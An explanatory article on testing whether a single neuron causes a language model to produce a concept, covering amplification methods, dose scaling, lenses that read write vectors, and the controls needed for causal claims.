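# Testing whether a single neuron causes a language model to produce a concept

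## What a neuron does and what it means to amplify one

In single-neuron amplification, a researcher raises the activation of one neuron in a language model while the model answers a question, and looks at how the answer changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's outputs by the computations behind them.

It is easy to find a neuron that is active whenever a text mentions volcanoes. That neuron might make the model write about volcanoes, or it might only respond to a word that other parts of the model handle. One way to find out is to raise the neuron's activation while the model writes something unrelated, such as a packing list, and check whether the list mentions volcanoes or lava.

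The method requires access to a model's internals, which in practice means using an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run. A typical choice is Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 442,368 neurons of the relevant kind, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues what happens when each one is pushed alone. Amplification changes one of these neurons. The mathematics of this operation is short, and it helps explain how changing a single number among so many could redirect a whole answer. It also shows that a positive result supports a narrower conclusion than it first appears to.

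### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token, appends it to the text and repeats. To make each prediction, it passes the text through a stack of layers, keeping one running vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the small model that *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) uses as its test case, the vector holds 896 numbers.

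Each layer has two main parts, attention and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention is the only step that carries information between token positions, always from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP block processes each position separately, so whatever it adds at one position can reach another only through attention in a later layer.

An MLP block widens the vector, transforms it and narrows it again. In the small Qwen model, it turns 896 numbers into 4,864 and then back into 896. Each of the 4,864 numbers in the middle is a neuron, and its value at a given token position is its activation. The narrowing step uses a matrix called the down-projection, in which each neuron has its own column, called its write vector. The neuron adds this fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream.

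In older designs a neuron compared the residual stream with one set of weights and output zero if the result was negative. Most current models use gated neurons instead, commonly a type called SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, give the anatomy. The neuron has two halves on its input side. Each half compares the residual stream with its own weight vector and yields one number; call them g (the gate) and u (the input). The activation a is then

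a = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. With u = 3, the activation is therefore about 11.8 when g = 4 (the gate is open) and about −0.2 when g = −4 (the gate is nearly shut).

With g = 4 and u = −3, though, the activation is −11.8. A gated neuron can have a large negative activation, in which case it adds the reverse of its write vector. Amplifying that effect means making the activation more negative. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name John when the prompt concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Its activations are always negative when its gate is open. Raising its activation would push the model away from "John", and an experimenter who tried only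 positive constants would conclude that the neuron had nothing to do with the name. The *Neuron Persona Library* avoids this error by pushing every neuron both up and down.

### Adding a constant

Amplification replaces the neuron's activation a with

a′ = a + c,

where c is a constant that the experimenter chooses. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, who used the method to shift models between buying and selling advice, apply exactly this rule at the input to the down-projection. They apply it at every token position, in the prompt and in the answer alike. All other neurons keep their computed values at that step, and the weights and the prompt stay as they were. In software the change takes a few lines: a "hook", a small function that runs whenever data passes a chosen point in the model. Take the hook away and the original model is back.

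There are three obvious ways to amplify a neuron: adding to its activation, multiplying its activation by some factor, and fixing its activation at a chosen value. These methods differ most clearly when the neuron's activation is zero.

| Original activation | Add 60 | Multiply by 5 | Fix at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 60.2 | 1 | 60 |
| −0.2 | 59.8 | −1 | 60 |
| 12 | 72 | 60 | 60 |

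*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) scales neurons by multiplying their activations, at the same point in the MLP block. This is a sensible way to strengthen behaviour that is already under way, but a poor way to test whether a volcano neuron can make the model mention volcanoes in a packing list. The neuron is inactive on a packing list, and multiplying its activation by five leaves a zero at zero and makes a slightly negative value more negative.

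Fixing the value does work on an idle neuron, but it discards the neuron's response to the text, since the activation is now 60 everywhere. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) call this a "hard" intervention in *Causal Abstraction*, a mathematical framework for experiments on networks, because a constant replaces the mechanism that computed the variable. Adding to the activation keeps that mechanism and shifts its result. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) tested both operations on neurons tied to particular languages, either adding a neuron's highest activation in the sentence to its current activation or replacing the current activation with it. On prompts where the neuron is close to idle, the two operations give nearly the same activation, as the first three rows of the table show.

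Clamping is a related operation that is easy to confuse with fixing a neuron's activation. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) defines clamping as subtracting whatever the residual stream already contains along a chosen direction, then adding a set amount. This removes what every other component had contributed along that direction, whereas fixing a neuron's activation replaces only that neuron's own contribution.

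### Why the push starts with the prompt

*Moment-KV* (2026) describes how a model handles the prompt and the answer in two phases, prefill and then decoding. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in a single parallel pass. For each prompt token, attention computes a key vector and a value vector and stores both in a cache. In decoding, the model produces one token at a time, and attention uses the cached keys and values to draw on earlier tokens.

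If the amplified neuron is in layer 10, the constant changes the residual stream at every prompt position from that layer upward during prefill, so layers 11 and above compute and store altered keys and values. Every token of the answer then attends to these altered keys and values. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes the change as spreading vertically through later layers and horizontally to future tokens, and warns that small changes can compound in both directions.

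Switching the hook on only after prefill would make the test weaker. The model would generate its answer using a record of the prompt computed without the amplification. The intervention also would not affect the first token of the answer, because the model predicts that token from the last position of the prompt.

Some prompt positions also matter more than others. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) traced behaviours that extra training had added to models and found that they depended especially on the system prompt, the last prompt token and the chat template (the fixed text that marks whose turn it is). Because those behaviours came from extra training, the finding applies to single neurons only by analogy. Still, it is a reason to record exactly which positions a push applies to, since "every prompt position" includes many tokens that the user never typed.

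The effect of amplifying a neuron also spreads through the generated text. Once the model has written "volcano", the word is part of the context, and even an unmodified model would then be more likely to continue writing about eruptions. The amplification therefore has to explain the first appearance of the concept, and later mentions do not each count as further evidence. Chawla and Dhiman (2026) make the same point about multi-turn conversations in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, where later replies reflect both the intervention and what the character has already said.

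### The same thing as adding a fixed vector

The output of an MLP block at one token position is a sum over its neurons, each contributing its activation times its write vector:

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ + …

Now add c to the activation of neuron n. Its term becomes (aₙ + c)wₙ, which is aₙwₙ + c wₙ. Everything else in the sum is as before, so

new output = old output + c wₙ.

Amplifying a neuron by c is exactly the same as leaving the neuron alone and adding the vector c wₙ to the block's output. The added vector is the same at every position, whatever the text. The *Neuron Persona Library* describes its procedure in the second form, as adding a multiple of the neuron's column to the residual stream after the layer. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* uses both descriptions. Its neuron 832 has a write vector of length 0.606, so raising the activation by 312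 adds a vector of length 189.

Single-neuron amplification is a special case of activation steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's internal state. Steering vectors usually come from comparing the model's states on contrasting texts, but in single-neuron amplification the vector is taken directly from the model's weights.

The vector c wₙ does not include the gate and input halves of the neuron, which determine when it becomes active. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". Amplification keeps the steering vector and overrides the gating. If two neurons in the same layer had the same write vector, but one was active on text about volcanoes and the other on text about tax law, amplifying them by the same constant would produce exactly the same answers. If volcanoes appeared in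 those answers, that would be evidence about the write vector and what later layers do with it, but not about what normally activates either neuron. Calling a neuron "the volcano neuron" requires evidence about both what activates it and what it writes, and amplification can supply only the latter.

The identity also fails in some models. Liu (2026) points out in *Leverage Is Not Reach* that Gemma-2 and Gemma-3, two generations of Google's open-weight models, normalise the MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream. The sum above still holds at the down-projection, but the normalisation then rescales it. As c grows, the rescaled output turns toward wₙ without getting much longer, and the other neurons' contributions shrink. This limits how far one neuron can move the stream, however large the constant. Adding c wₙ directly to the residual stream has no such limit. For these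 models, the two procedures are therefore different experiments, and a neuron that fails under one might succeed under the other.

### How hard to push

A constant of 60 means nothing by itself. Write vectors differ in length, so the same constant can be a shove for one neuron and a nudge for its neighbour. The residual stream differs in length too, between layers and between models. Chawla and Dhiman therefore set the constant from a dose:

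c = dose × m / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the neuron's write vector, and m is the typical length of the residual stream just after the neuron's layer. m is the median length over the tokens of a fixed reference passage, measured once with no amplification. The median excludes the first token because the residual stream is abnormally long there in many models.

If the residual stream has a typical length of 100, the write vector has length 0.5 and the dose is 0.3, the constant is 0.3 × 100 / 0.5 = 60. The added vector then has length 60 × 0.5 = 30, which is 30% of the residual stream's typical length. A neuron with a write vector of length 2 would need a constant of only 15 to add a vector of the same length. Adjusting the constant in this way makes it fair to compare a neuron with a randomly chosen one from the same layer, because with equal constants the neuron with the longer write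 vector would add a longer vector.

A dose of 0.3 usually changes the residual stream's direction much more than its length. Liu measured the angle between write vectors and the residual stream and found them close to perpendicular before any push, with a few exceptions. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 30 to one of length 100 gives a vector of length √(100² + 30²), or about 104, turned about 17 degrees from the original. The change in direction matters because later layers normalise the residual stream before reading it, which discards its length and keeps its direction.

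Doses from different studies are not interchangeable. The *Neuron Persona Library* takes its median over the tokens of the tested prompt, while Chawla and Dhiman take theirs over their reference passage, so a dose of 0.3 does not mean quite the same thing in both. Park and colleagues report raw constants, such as −11.44 for the neuron they selected in Qwen3-8B and +3.55 for the one in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and they warn that these numbers cannot be compared across models.

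The formula scales the push to the residual stream and doesn't account for how strongly the neuron usually activates. A constant of 60 may be far beyond any activation the neuron reaches on ordinary text, in which case the experiment puts the model in a state it would never enter without intervention.

### From occurring together to causing

Recording a neuron's activation over many texts shows that the neuron tends to be active when the concept is present. This pattern has at least three possible explanations. The neuron may help cause the model to produce the concept. The text may cause both, as when the word "volcano" activates the neuron while other parts of the model lead it to write about volcanoes. Or earlier layers may have already determined that the model will produce the concept, and the neuron may reflect this without contributing to it. More recordings of the same kind can't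 distinguish between these explanations, because the recordings would look the same under all three.

An intervention can distinguish the first arrangement from the second and third. The experimenter sets the neuron's activation from outside, so neither the text nor the earlier layers can account for the change, and then watches the output. In the second and third arrangements, nothing about volcanoes should follow. Language models suit this kind of experiment unusually well because one can run the same prompt twice, with the same random seed, and let the two runs differ only in the hook, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same morning. Geiger and colleagues draw a similar contrast with brains, economies and the weather, which cannot be measured and manipulated so exactly.

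Two different causal claims are in play, and each has its own test. Sufficiency, in the sense used here, means that raising the neuron's activation is enough to bring the concept about in the tested setting. In symbols, the quantity of interest is the difference

P(concept appears | prompt, a + c) − P(concept appears | prompt, a),

and amplification measures it directly. Necessity means that the concept, or a correct answer that depends on it, disappears when the neuron's normal contribution is removed. Testing that calls for the opposite operation, which is to silence the neuron on a prompt where the concept would otherwise appear.

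Neither claim implies the other. A neuron could be sufficient without being necessary, because other neurons write similar vectors and can make up for its absence. This is a realistic possibility, since Shone and Dunlap find that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. A neuron could also be necessary without being sufficient, if it supplies only one of several components that the model needs together.

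The phrase "in the tested setting" is an important limit in the definition of sufficiency. A light switch is enough to light a room only if the wiring, bulb and power station are in place. Similarly, a neuron is sufficient only given the later layers that turn its write vector into words, and only for the model, dose and kind of prompt tested.

An experiment can most easily go wrong in its choice of prompt. If the prompt asks about mountains in Iceland, the model is likely to mention volcanoes anyway. Amplifying the neuron might raise the share of answers that mention them from 70% to 90%, which would still be an effect, but the prompt would have supplied the concept and the neuron would at most have made it more frequent. A benign prompt avoids this problem because it is an ordinary request, such as one for a packing list, that neither mentions nor invites the concept. If volcanoes appear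 in the packing list only when the neuron is amplified, the prompt doesn't explain them. The neuron also starts near zero on a benign prompt, so the test measures what the neuron can introduce, regardless of its prior activity.

Whether a prompt is benign depends on the concept. The *Neuron Persona Library* asks its models only "Who are you?" This prompt is neutral about any particular character, since Qwen3-8B normally replies that it is a language model made by Alibaba, but it does ask for an identity. Chawla and Dhiman, whose concept was emotional distance, gave their chatbot a name and a reply length but no personality, and kept the prompt the same with and without amplification. Yet a reply to a friend's invitation can hardly avoid showing some warmth or coolness. The prompt in Park and colleagues' main test goes further by requiring the model to choose "buy" or "sell". A neuron that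 changes this choice has a real causal effect, but switching the model between two options in the prompt is easier than making it raise a topic the prompt doesn't suggest.

A benign prompt rules out one alternative explanation, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that a push of that size along any neuron's write vector would have made the model drift off its subject and produce something strange. The model might have produced volcanoes by chance. The only way to find out is to apply the same push to other neurons.

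## Evidence without intervention: what activates a neuron and what its weights write

An experimenter needs a reason to choose a particular neuron to amplify, because a single model has hundreds of thousands of them. Two kinds of evidence, neither of which requires changing the model, can suggest that a neuron makes it write about a concept such as volcanoes. Gerstner and Schütze distinguish input-centred analysis, which looks for the texts that activate a neuron, from output-centred analysis, which uses the neuron's weights to work out what it would do to the output. Input-centred analysis is probably more common, and a phrase like "the volcano neuron" is usually based on it, but amplification tests a claim about the neuron's effect on output.

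### From passages to labels

In an input-centred study, the researcher runs the model over a large collection of text passages, records the neuron's activation at each token, and ranks the passages by their highest activation. The highest-ranked passages are the neuron's top-activating examples. For example, if the researcher reads the first twenty and nearly all of them mention volcanoes, they label the neuron "volcanoes".

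Nobody can do this by hand for a whole model. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Steven Bills and colleagues, used GPT-4 to read the passages instead. An explainer received the top passages as lists of tokens, with activations rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description. A simulator then received only the description and a new passage, and predicted the activation at each token. The description scored high if the predictions tracked the real activations.

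The neurons belonged to GPT-2, and few of them yielded good descriptions. Cammarata, who started the project, says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of its neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that the scores also fell sharply as the model under study grew.

A year later Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They drew passages from a million chatbot conversations and ten billion tokens of web text. For each neuron their explainer wrote 25 candidate descriptions, and a simulator used each one to guess the neuron's activations on 20 new top-activating passages and 5 random ones. A description's score is the correlation between the guessed and real activations, so 1 is a perfect match. The random passages lower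 the scores of vague descriptions, because a description that fits everything leads the simulator to guess high activation where there is none. For one neuron in the last layer, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The best description for each neuron scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. At about 4.6 cents a neuron, describing the whole model would cost roughly $21,000.

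More recent methods let the explainer revise its descriptions. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits each neuron's top passages into groups, describes each group separately and rewrites each description several times based on its score, which raises the scores by 0.05 to 0.10. It finds about five groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and a little over two in Qwen3-4B.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having AI agents run experiments on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them. A judge model that sees only a neuron's description can tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Where the neuron is strongly active, replacing its real activations with ones simulated from the description repairs 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. In a preliminary audit of another model, Qwen3-32B,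 Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. That figure and the 1.7% from 2023 come from different models and different standards, so the gap overstates the progress. Still, automated descriptions now predict rather well when a neuron will be active.

### What a good label leaves open

Replacing a neuron's write vector with zeros would stop the neuron from affecting anything, but its recorded activations on a fixed passage would not change. The neuron computes its activation from the residual stream entering its MLP block, and its output goes only to later layers. The ranking of passages by activation would therefore stay the same, the explainer would write the same label, and the label would earn the same score. Because this procedure gives the same result whether or not the neuron can affect the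 model, it cannot show that the neuron produces anything.

The label is still some evidence of what the neuron writes, because training shapes a neuron's input weights and its write vector together. A neuron that is active on volcanoes probably writes something useful in passages about volcanoes. But at the token "volcano", the model has to predict the next token, which is seldom "volcano" again. A neuron active there might make "erupted" more likely, mark the passage as geology for later layers, or make a repetition of "volcano" less likely. The neuron detects the concept in all three cases, but in the last one, amplifying the neuron would make the model less likely to produce the word.

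A neuron may also activate alongside the component that produces a concept without helping to produce it. That component may be in the same MLP block, where thousands of neurons receive input from the same residual stream. Volcano passages can be among those that most strongly activate a neuron even if it does nothing to make the model write about volcanoes and another neuron in the block does.

A neuron's highest activations may also be unrepresentative of its weaker ones. Choi and colleagues found that some of the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on activations below the top percentile, where their descriptions might not apply. Cammarata describes a milder case, a Titanic neuron that activates more weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, report that different concepts often occupy partly separate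 ranges of a single unit's values in GPT-2. Their units are coordinates of the vector that passes between layers, so the result may not hold for MLP neurons.

The best reason to worry less about this comes from Tigges and colleagues, who removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass and found that the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. They attribute most of a neuron's influence to activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This is good evidence that strong activations matter most, but weaker evidence that twenty passages represent them, because the top 3% of a ten-billion-token collection is 300 million tokens.

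Labels also depend on the text collection, as Bolukbasi and colleagues pointed out in 2021. Shone and Dunlap count this among the observations that led researchers away from single neurons. For example, a collection of tax rulings contains no passages about volcanoes, so the volcano neuron's list would fill up with whichever other passages activated it most. A larger collection reduces the problem but does not remove it. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used could write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of existing text.

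Even with the passages fixed, the label can depend on which explainer writes it. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, shows three automated labels for one feature of Llama-3.1-8B. (The feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few learned features, so it is not a neuron.) One explainer wrote "scientific texts". Another named a particular protein complex, PRC2, and the chemical change it makes to histones. The third described scientific jargon and acronyms, especially from molecular biology. All three labels may fit the same passages, but they suggest different effects from pushing the feature. If the model were writing a packing list, the second label might lead us to expect a mention of PRC2, and the other two only more technical language.

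### Four combinations of signs

Ranking passages by highest activation shows only part of what a gated neuron does. Its gate value g and input value u can each be positive or negative, and GLUScope, a tool by Gerstner and Schütze, shows passages for all four sign combinations. When g is negative, Swish(g) is a small negative number, never lower than about −0.28, so multiplying it by a negative u gives a small positive activation. For example, if g = −1.3 and u = −3, the activation is about 0.8.

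One example is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B-0424, a model with public training data. The neuron's write vector closely matches the direction that raises the probability of the word "again".

| Gate g | Input u | Activation | Effect | What they found for the "again" neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive, can be large | adds the write vector | no obvious pattern |
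| positive | negative | negative, can be large | subtracts the write vector | 67.7% of all cases; the next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| negative | positive | negative, usually small | subtracts a little of it | no obvious pattern |
| negative | negative | positive, usually small | adds a little of it | 17.34% of all cases; in the strongest ones "again" is often correct or plausible as the next token |

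The bottom row shows the clearest connection with "again". Both of the neuron's input weight vectors align with the reverse of the "again" direction. When the residual stream already points toward "again", g and u are both negative, and the neuron adds a little more of the "again" direction. A typical case is the token "once" just before "again".

An ordinary list of top-activating examples would have missed this, because the larger activations from the top row would have filled it. The strongest of those is on the word "door", and the next is on the last syllable of "volcanoes". A list of the most negative activations would have included the adverbs, which is closer, but in those passages the neuron pushes the model away from "again".

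### A neuron for "John"

A neuron's label can differ even more plainly from its output. The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Shone and Dunlap call L28 n2760, adds "John" when a prompt concerns the fourth Gospel and also when it concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The automated description of when this neuron activates, from the database by Choi and colleagues, does not mention John.

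The description probably missed the next word these passages share because it follows the subject of the text. A guide to cracking passwords and a question about the New Testament have different subjects, and the explainer had little reason to look for a shared next word. The neuron's sign is a less likely explanation. This neuron works through negative activations, which a procedure that collected only high ones would miss, but Choi and colleagues collected the most positive and most negative passages separately and described both sides of every neuron.

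Neuron L28 n2760 is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, since it is active on unrelated things, but its output does one thing. Shone and Dunlap sampled many neurons and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Their finding is one side of a continuing dispute over how many neurons are polysemantic. Someone looking for a "John" neuron to amplify would find L28 n2760 by reading its weights, but never by searching the descriptions.

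### Reading words from the write vector

A model converts its final residual stream into a prediction with a matrix called the unembedding, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The score of a token is the dot product of its vector with the residual stream, after a normalisation. Since a neuron adds a multiple of its write vector w to that stream, its direct contribution to the score of token t is

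activation × (eₜ · w),

where eₜ is the token's unembedding vector. Computing eₜ · w for the whole vocabulary and sorting the results gives a list of the words that the neuron directly promotes, with the words that it suppresses at the bottom. This is the logit lens applied to a write vector. It needs no text collection, and nobody has to run the model.

Suppose the product is 0.02 for "volcano" and −0.01 for "tent". Raising the activation by 60 then raises the score of "volcano" by 1.2 and lowers that of "tent" by 0.6. If the final normalisation did not change the scale, the odds of "volcano" against "tent" would rise by a factor of e^1.8, or about 6. A neuron whose activations are negative when its gate is open, like the one for "John", instead raises the scores of the words at the bottom of the list.

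EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, applies the same projection to sparse-autoencoder features and gives the explainer both the promoted tokens and the top-activating passages. The resulting description is sharper because it combines evidence about when a feature is active with evidence about what it causes. For planning an amplification experiment, though, it is better to keep the two kinds of evidence separate, because a reader of the combined description can't tell which kind a word is based on.

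The projection can miss a neuron's effect in two ways. Some neurons in the final layer write mostly into directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so the projection gives no meaningful words. These "entropy neurons" still change how confident the model is, because they alter the length of the residual stream and therefore the scale of the final normalisation. The more serious problem is that, for neurons in earlier layers, the projection leaves out all the later layers. A write vector from layer 10, for example, goes through every layer above it before it reaches the unembedding.

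### Lenses that allow for later layers

A lens is a method that turns a model's internal vectors into readable output. *The logit lens zoo*, a survey of lenses by mischief (2026), defines the term loosely and says only that a lens's output is "maybe causally relevant". The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, has a better claim to causal relevance than most. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal of Anthropic's interpretability team. According to Anthropic's plain-language account, the J-lens aims to find, for every word, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to use that word later.

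The Jacobian here is a table of how much each number in the final residual stream changes when a number in an earlier layer's stream changes slightly. *jacobian-lens*, the code that accompanies the paper, averages this table over many prompts and token positions to get one matrix J per layer. The lens multiplies a vector by J and then applies the unembedding. The average also includes effects on later positions, so a word can rank highly even if the model is not about to say it.

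Shone and Dunlap apply the J-lens to write vectors, and for them it has a particular meaning. If h is the residual stream at the neuron's layer, a small push changes the final stream as follows:

final(h + c w) ≈ final(h) + c × (∂final/∂h) w.

Amplifying a neuron adds exactly c w to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's write vector. Averaged over many texts, the resulting change is c J w, so the J-lens reading of w predicts the result of the amplification experiment.

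The average predicts the experiment's result only roughly. The approximation holds for small changes, and adding a vector 30% as long as the residual stream is not a small change. The average also covers many kinds of text, while the experiment uses a few prompts. If a write vector promotes "volcano" in geography essays but nothing in particular in lists, "volcano" will appear in the average, but adding the vector while the model writes a packing list may have no visible effect.

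Later versions mostly clean up the average. The R-lens changes the rule for tracing effects backwards through the network, and in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, its measured advantage is cleaner readings in early layers. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, also addresses positions that contribute mostly noise. It sorts a layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the bad clusters. On their tests it brings out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. But the result is still one fixed matrix per layer, so it can't capture how a write vector's effect depends on the context.

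### How well the readings predict a push

Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for steering by their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readings, using either an AI agent or a simple similarity search. The chosen neurons' write vectors steered models about as well as trained steering vectors. So researchers can find neurons that steer a model using evidence gathered without intervention. Because the selection combined all three kinds of evidence, the result doesn't show how much the J-lens readings of the write vectors contributed.

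Running the J-lens in reverse gives a cleaner but much smaller check. Makwana's *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (2026) used the lens to derive a direction from a few words that represent a behaviour, then added that direction to Qwen3-1.7B. The method worked well for simple behaviours such as answering in capital letters, but it was brittle and prone to hallucination for complex behaviours that a few words can't capture. This was a personal project on a laptop with one small model, and the directions were not the write vectors of single neurons. Still, it suggests that lens-guided work is better suited to a concept with an obvious vocabulary, such as volcanoes, than to a mood or a style.

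### Detecting a concept and promoting it

A neuron can detect a concept, promote it in the output, do both or do neither. Raising the neuron's activation tests only whether it promotes the concept. If raising a well-labelled volcano neuron leaves the packing list unchanged, the label may still correctly describe when the neuron is active.

In a model that predicts the next token, the two roles are also easy to confuse. Cammarata gives the example of the Titanic neuron, which seemed to have several unrelated functions besides the ship, but was often active just before the word "boat". The tool that judged its passages used only the preceding text, so it missed what they had in common. Cutting passages off at the point of highest activation would hide this kind of pattern, but an experimenter can avoid this by checking which token comes next.

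The write vector alone doesn't show whether a neuron causes the model to produce a concept either, because its effect depends on which later components read it. In a May note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. They studied learned features, but the same reasoning should apply to neurons, since a write vector that no later component responds to can't change the output much except through the direct path to the unembedding.

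Connections read from the weights can also mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies large weights between components that are never active together on real text. These weights suggest a function that the model does not have. They are probably a by-product of fitting many features into a residual stream with fewer dimensions. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found many connections that went unused across millions of tokens.

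Amplifying a neuron does not automatically rule out connections that the model doesn't normally use. On a benign prompt, the experimenter activates the neuron where it is normally idle, so it may be active alongside components that it never coincides with in ordinary text. If one of its unused connections promotes text about volcanoes, reading the weights will lead the experimenter to predict volcanoes, and amplification will make the packing list mention lava, even though the model does not otherwise use that connection.

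## Amplifying one neuron in controlled experiments

A few answers from a model with one neuron amplified are weak evidence that the neuron causes the model to produce the concept, because the prompt, a lucky choice of neuron or the amount of amplification could also explain them. A controlled experiment rules out these explanations one at a time.

### From choosing a neuron to running the controls

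The experimenter chooses the neuron using one set of texts and tests it on new ones, so that luck in the selection can't explain the result. Qwen3.5-4B, for instance, has 294,912 neurons (32 layers of 9,216). If someone amplified each one on the same ten prompts and kept the neuron that made the model mention volcanoes most often, that neuron's high score would be partly due to luck on those prompts.

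Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applies this rule strictly to steering vectors built from contrasting answers. Raj chooses the layer and strength on one set of data, then tests them unchanged on another set and does not choose again if the test fails. Gains in the target behaviour carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets. Claims about side effects were less reliable. Among settings chosen to keep the loss of accuracy on standard benchmarks within one percentage point, only 37.5% passed both the behavioural test and the one-point limit on new data.

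The experimenter also fixes the amplification strength before the test. Trying ten strengths on each prompt and reporting the best result would give the chosen neuron ten chances to produce the concept. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for each concept into halves, choose the strength on one half and report results on the other.

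The experimenter then uses new, benign prompts to rule out the explanation that the prompt supplied the concept. Several prompts are better than one, since a packing list for a hiking trip might lead the model to mention volcanoes more readily than an email about a late parcel. The experimenter runs each prompt with the neuron unchanged, with its activation increased, with its activation decreased by the same amount, and with the same increase applied to other neurons.

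The run with no push shows whether the model would have mentioned volcanoes anyway. The reversed push tests whether the direction of the write vector matters. If doses of 0.3 and −0.3 both bring up volcanoes, the direction can't be the reason, because the two added vectors are opposites, and general disruption becomes the likelier cause. The reversed push is more informative when the concept has an opposite that readers can see in the text. Reversing a warmth neuron should make replies colder, but reversing a volcano neuron should only keep volcanoes out of a packing list that never included them, which looks the same as no effect.

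The random-neuron control rules out the explanation that any push of that size would have had the same effect. It is needed because random pushes can have effects of their own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which used 100 seeds per condition, a random direction lowered the measure of "social" content in text from the model OLMo by 6.58 percentage points, and by 7.81 points at twice the strength. The direction under test moved the measure much further, to 23.70 points above the random result with one sign and 17.78 points below it with the other. Anyone who compared it only with the unsteered model would have misjudged how much of the change was specific to that direction.

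The number of random neurons matters too. If the chosen neuron were no different from three random ones, it would still have the largest effect one time in four. Using 19 random neurons lowers that chance to one in twenty, though a large gap between the chosen neuron's effect and the others' is also evidence that it differs.

Comparison with a random direction can also be too easy a test. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a direction for a particular task with others of equal length. In Llama, the task direction had an effect of 0.824 and no other exceeded 0.085. In Qwen, the task direction had an effect of 0.544, which was higher than a random direction's 0.175 but lower than those of three non-random comparison directions, which scored between 0.612 and 0.665. Random neurons are probably a tougher test than random vectors, because training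 has shaped their write vectors. Neurons that were narrowly rejected in the original selection, or that seem to handle a related concept, would be tougher still.

Raj uses two further controls that would suit single neurons. The first compares the chosen direction with one that changes the model's output on unrelated material by the same amount, instead of one with the same length. The second scrambles the labels on the selection texts and repeats the search. Applied to neurons, this would test the search itself, since one of the 294,912 neurons will always show the largest difference between two sets of texts, even if the texts were sorted at random. Raj's steering vectors did much better than both controls and random directions of the same length.

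### Scoring the answers

Somebody then has to decide whether the concept is there. Hundreds of answers are a lot to read, so researchers usually hand them to another language model, the judge. Wu and colleagues ask the judge for three scores from 0 to 2: how well the answer incorporates the concept, how closely it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. They combine these with a harmonic mean,

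overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency),

and set the result to zero if any score is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A packing list that turns into "lava lava lava" gets 2 for the concept and 0 for fluency, so its overall score is 0.

The fluency and relevance scores help detect whether amplification has broken the model. They are needed because amplifying the neuron more strongly can easily raise the concept score, but may also damage the output. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 steering methods and baselines in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* and found that the intended effect and the side effects generally grow together. The combined score suits someone who wants a usable chatbot. For a causal test, it is better to report the three scores separately, because the combined score would be 0 both when amplification makes the model write about lava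 but leaves it unable to write a list, and when amplification has no effect.

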